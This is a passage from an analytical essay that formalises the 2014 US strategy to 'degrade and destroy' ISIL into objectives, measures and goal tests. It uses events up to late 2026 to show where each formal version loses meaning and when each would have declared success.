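Among the objectives on the left, intelligence is only a means, but feeding displaced people and protecting American cities would be worth doing even if the group survived. A program that kept only what helps to destroy the group might drop the last two.

The fact sheet is explicit about the logic of one line. It argues that "only a united Iraq", with a government that all communities support, can defeat ISIL, which makes $o_1$ a necessary condition:

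$$d \Rightarrow o_1$$

Iraq's government declared victory over the Islamic State in December 2017. Less than three months earlier, Iraq's Kurds had voted for independence, and federal troops had then taken the city of Kirkuk from them. Either the claim was wrong, or defeating the Islamic State meant something more lasting than retaking the cities. If staff had recorded the claim as an assumption, someone would have had to decide which was true.

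The Kurdish vote also shows how two lines can conflict. The United States armed and trained Kurdish forces to build partner capacity, while supporting a government in Baghdad that opposed Kurdish independence. A planner has to treat partners, much like the adversary, as people who respond to a plan by pursuing their own aims.

Syria is the clearest case, because the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led militia, did much of the ground fighting and then guarded the prisoners, while Türkiye, a NATO ally, saw the SDF as a threat on its border. In January 2026 Syria's new government took over the northeast, and the SDF retreated from about a dozen prisons and camps. About 200 detainees escaped from one prison, according to the Lead Inspector General for Operation Inherent Resolve (2026), who oversees the American military campaign. Guards recaptured most of them, but as many as 20,000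 people left the al-Hol camp, and the whereabouts of most are unknown.

By then Washington was working with Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who once led al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. According to Security Council Report (2026), the UN took him off its sanctions list in November 2025, the month Syria joined the coalition. The UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026) notes that Islamic State cells now consider him a priority target. A sensible 2014 rule against helping al-Qaeda's affiliates would have excluded him, and a program would have kept applying it.

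The nine lines are also not ranked. A program that weighted them equally could score 67 percent by completing the six on intelligence, money, messaging, recruits, the homeland and aid, while the group still held Mosul.

Counting lines doesn't reveal priorities either, because each organization had its own list. The State Department's *The Global Coalition to Counter ISIL* gives five lines for the coalition, under the aim "degrade and defeat". By 2025 the military task force had three: deny the group its area of operations, build partner forces and sustain the coalition. If all lines are weighted equally, the two on safe haven and partner forces make up 22 percent of the nine-line list and 67 percent of the three-line list. The task force's list was never meant to cover diplomacy or aid, so its shorter length doesn't necessarily mean that leaders changed their priorities. But a program that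 weighted lines equally would change the priorities if it received a different list.

An aim outside all these lists could also take priority. In April 2026 the United States paused training for Iraq's security forces to make Baghdad restrain militias aligned with Iran. Countering Iran evidently mattered more that spring than building partner capacity, and a planner could not have learned that from any list of lines of effort against the Islamic State.

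| Original words | Formal version | What it drops | Could a planner exploit the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine "core elements" | $A \land o_1 \land \dots \land o_9 \Rightarrow F\,G\,d$ | Ranking, and which lines matter for their own sake | Yes, by finishing the easy lines |
| "Building partner capacity" | $o_3$ | What partners want | Yes, by arming one partner that may fight another |

### From the objectives to measures

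Four measures come up repeatedly in the public record: populated territory ($T$, as a share of what the group once held), members ($N$), income ($R$) and attacks per month ($K$). The objectives then become limits:

$$T = 0, \qquad N \le n^*, \qquad R \le r^*, \qquad K \le k^*$$

Of territory, members and money, only territory has an obvious end point, because a state can realistically aim to take all of the group's towns but not all of its members or money. The 2014 fact sheet lists the sources of income to reduce (oil and plunder, extortion, ransoms and donations) but doesn't say by how much.

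Officials could also easily report progress on territory. The White House's *Here's What You Need to Know About Our Strategy to Defeat ISIL* (2015) put the loss at more than 20 to 25 percent of the populated territory the group once controlled. Progress was harder to show in the number of members. The CIA estimated in September 2014 that the group had between 20,000 and 31,500 fighters in Iraq and Syria. In 2018, after the group had lost nearly all its towns, the UN still estimated 20,000 to 30,000 members, according to SBS's *UN report*. By the first half of 2023, the UN's estimate was 5,000 to 7,000, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts*.

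These estimates show that a program measuring the campaign by membership could have recorded almost no progress during the years when the territory figures looked best. The estimates come from different organizations and probably count different people, so they can't show that membership stayed level until 2018.

HSToday's *DoD OIG* summarizes the inspector general's report on the final three months of 2019, which found that the group was still raising funds after losing its last territory. Central Command described it as cohesive, with its command structure intact even after Baghdadi's death.

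Admiral Cooper of Central Command told senators in May 2026 that attacks in both countries were at their lowest since 2013 and had fallen 70 percent since 2023. This is good evidence that the group is weak, but the comparison with 2013 is not reassuring, because the group took Mosul the next year. Attacks also fall when fighters hide to rebuild. The Defense Intelligence Agency thinks the group in Iraq is concentrating on survival, which supports the view that it is weak there.

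Attacks in Syria declined after American troops left in April. A program that learned from this pattern might recommend withdrawal as a way to reduce terrorism. But Syria's government was extending its control in the same months, which could explain the decline just as well.

Every count of the group's fighters leaves some people out. Captured fighters are excluded, though they can rejoin the group if a prison changes hands. Army Times' *Airstrike killed senior ISIS commander in Syria, CENTCOM says* (2026) reports that the military moved over 5,000 detainees from Syria to Iraq in early 2026 as security deteriorated. Counts for Iraq and Syria also omit the group's West African branch, which carried out more than 500 attacks between January and October 2025, according to the UN Security Council's monitoring team.

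| Original words | Formal version | What it drops | Could a planner exploit the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Denying ISIL safe-haven" | $T = 0$ | Deserts, hidden cells, prisons | Yes, by clearing only the places where people live |
| "Disrupting ISIL's finances" | $R \le r^*$ | How much income is too much | Yes, if it may choose $r^*$ |
| "No longer a threat" | $K \le k^*$ | Other countries, and why attacks fell | Yes, by pushing fighters across a border |

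### From the measures to a score or a goal test

A score would combine the measures. The simplest version uses two of them, with $N_0$ as the number of members in 2014:

$$V = w_T\,(1 - T) + w_N\left(1 - \frac{N}{N_0}\right)$$

If we round the territory remaining in 2018 down to zero and take the middle of each membership estimate (25,750 in 2014 and 25,000 in 2018), the territory part scores 1 and the membership part about 0.03. The campaign then scores 0.81 with weights of 0.8 on territory and 0.2 on members, but 0.22 with the weights reversed. Whether the war looks nearly won or barely begun therefore depends on the weights, and no published document records which weights Obama or his successor held.

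A goal test doesn't need the weights, but whoever writes it has to choose one meaning of "destroy". If the test covers more than territory, it also needs the limits $n^*$, $r^*$ and $k^*$.

| Original words | Formal version | What it drops | Could a planner exploit the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Degrade" | A rising score $V$ | The president's weights | Yes, by gaining on the easiest measure |
| "Destroy" | $T = 0$, or all four limits met | The choice of meaning and limits | Yes, by using the weakest test that fits the words |

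### Which version would have reported success

The group lost its last populated territory, the Syrian village of Baghouz, in March 2019. Leaders had already disagreed about what this loss would mean. In December 2018 President Trump announced that the United States had defeated the group in Syria and that American troops would come home. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis resigned the next day, citing differences over how to treat allies. Some troops stayed, and the last left Syria in April 2026.

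The U.S.-led coalition's military mission in Iraq ended on 30 September 2026. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called it the mission "that defeated ISIS in Iraq" (Gulf Times, *US formally concludes mission in Iraq*, 2026) and said Iraqi forces would "keep IS remnants suppressed" (Xinhua, *U.S.-led coalition concludes anti-IS operation in Iraq*, 2026). The Pentagon declared the group defeated "as an organized military threat" (CBS News, *U.S. military declares end of anti-ISIS Operation Inherent Resolve in Iraq*, 2026). Iraq's prime minister, Ali al-Zaidi, said the same day that the battle against terrorism wasn't over (Xinhua, *Iraq announces end of U.S.-led int'l coalition's anti-IS mission*, 2026).

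The remnants were still killing people two months later. The Kurdish news agency ANHA's *11 attacks linked to ISIS recorded in Syria last month* (2026) lists 11 attacks and clashes in November, most of them attributed to the group. In one attack, someone drove a motorbike loaded with explosives at a security building in Hasakah, and two members of the security forces died (The National, *Two members of Syrian security forces killed in ISIS attack*, 2026).

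| Version of the aim | When a program would have reported success |
|---|---|
| The group has less territory than in September 2014 | By November 2015 |
| It holds no populated territory in Iraq | December 2017 |
| It holds none in Iraq or Syria ($d_1$) | March 2019 |
| It has held none for 24 months | March 2021 |
| Local forces can maintain its defeat alone | Disputed in September 2026 |
| It is no longer a threat ($d_4$) | No date, because nobody set a limit |
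| No leadership directs fighters in Iraq or Syria ($d_2$) | Not by December 2026, on the evidence of continuing attacks |
| Nobody fights in its name ($d_3$) | Not by December 2026 |

The Pentagon's phrase "organized military threat" is closest to $d_1$, which had already been true for seven and a half years by September 2026, so it doesn't explain what changed that month. Washington and Baghdad had agreed in 2024 on a timetable for ending the mission, and al-Zaidi treated 30 September as a firm deadline.

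The task force's own mission was to help local forces "until they can independently maintain the enduring defeat of ISIS", which is a condition rather than a date. In the summer of 2026, Central Command judged that the regional government of Iraq's Kurds could not yet fully take over the responsibilities the United States had supported. A program would have withdrawn the troops if it checked the calendar, but kept them, at least in the Kurdish region, if it checked the condition. Leaving may well have been right, since foreign troops need their host's consent and their presence gave Iran-backed militias an excuse to keep their weapons, but the mission statement includes neither reason.

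The threat-based version is the hardest to judge because the answer varies by place. In August 2026 UN officials told the Security Council that pressure had significantly constrained the group in Iraq. They also called it a serious threat to international peace, with a dispersed structure and affiliates that share an ideology, according to the United Nations' *Strong International Cooperation, Concrete Action Key to Defeat Da'esh's Expansive, Adaptive Network* (2026). The 2014 fact sheet named Iraq, the region, the United States and "our partners", so the result depends on whether Nigeria counts as one of those partners.

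### Repairs and decisions

Better notation would recover much of what the translation lost. Obama stated the limit on combat troops, so a translator only had to copy it into the constraints. Adding $G$ would require the defeat to last. Separate entries for detainees, deserts and foreign branches would keep them in the counts. The claim that only a united Iraq could win belongs beside the first line of effort, where events in 2017 could have contradicted it.

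Other losses needed a decision that no public document records:

- which meaning of "destroy" counted
- how much delay was acceptable, and at what cost in lives
- how many members, attacks and dollars the United States could live with
- which line of effort came first when two conflicted
- whether a raid counted as combat

Nobody had to settle all of this in September 2014, because the opening air strikes served every meaning of "destroy" and Obama could reasonably wait to see how strong the group was. By March 2019 waiting was much harder to defend. The group's army no longer held a town, so only the organization and the idea were left to fight, and those require different forces.

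The partners' behavior belongs in neither group because it had to be forecast. Neither a notation nor a decision by an American president could have settled what the SDF would do about the prisons if a government in Damascus advanced on them. A planner could have asked for that forecast as soon as the specification listed "the SDF guards the prisoners" as an assumption.
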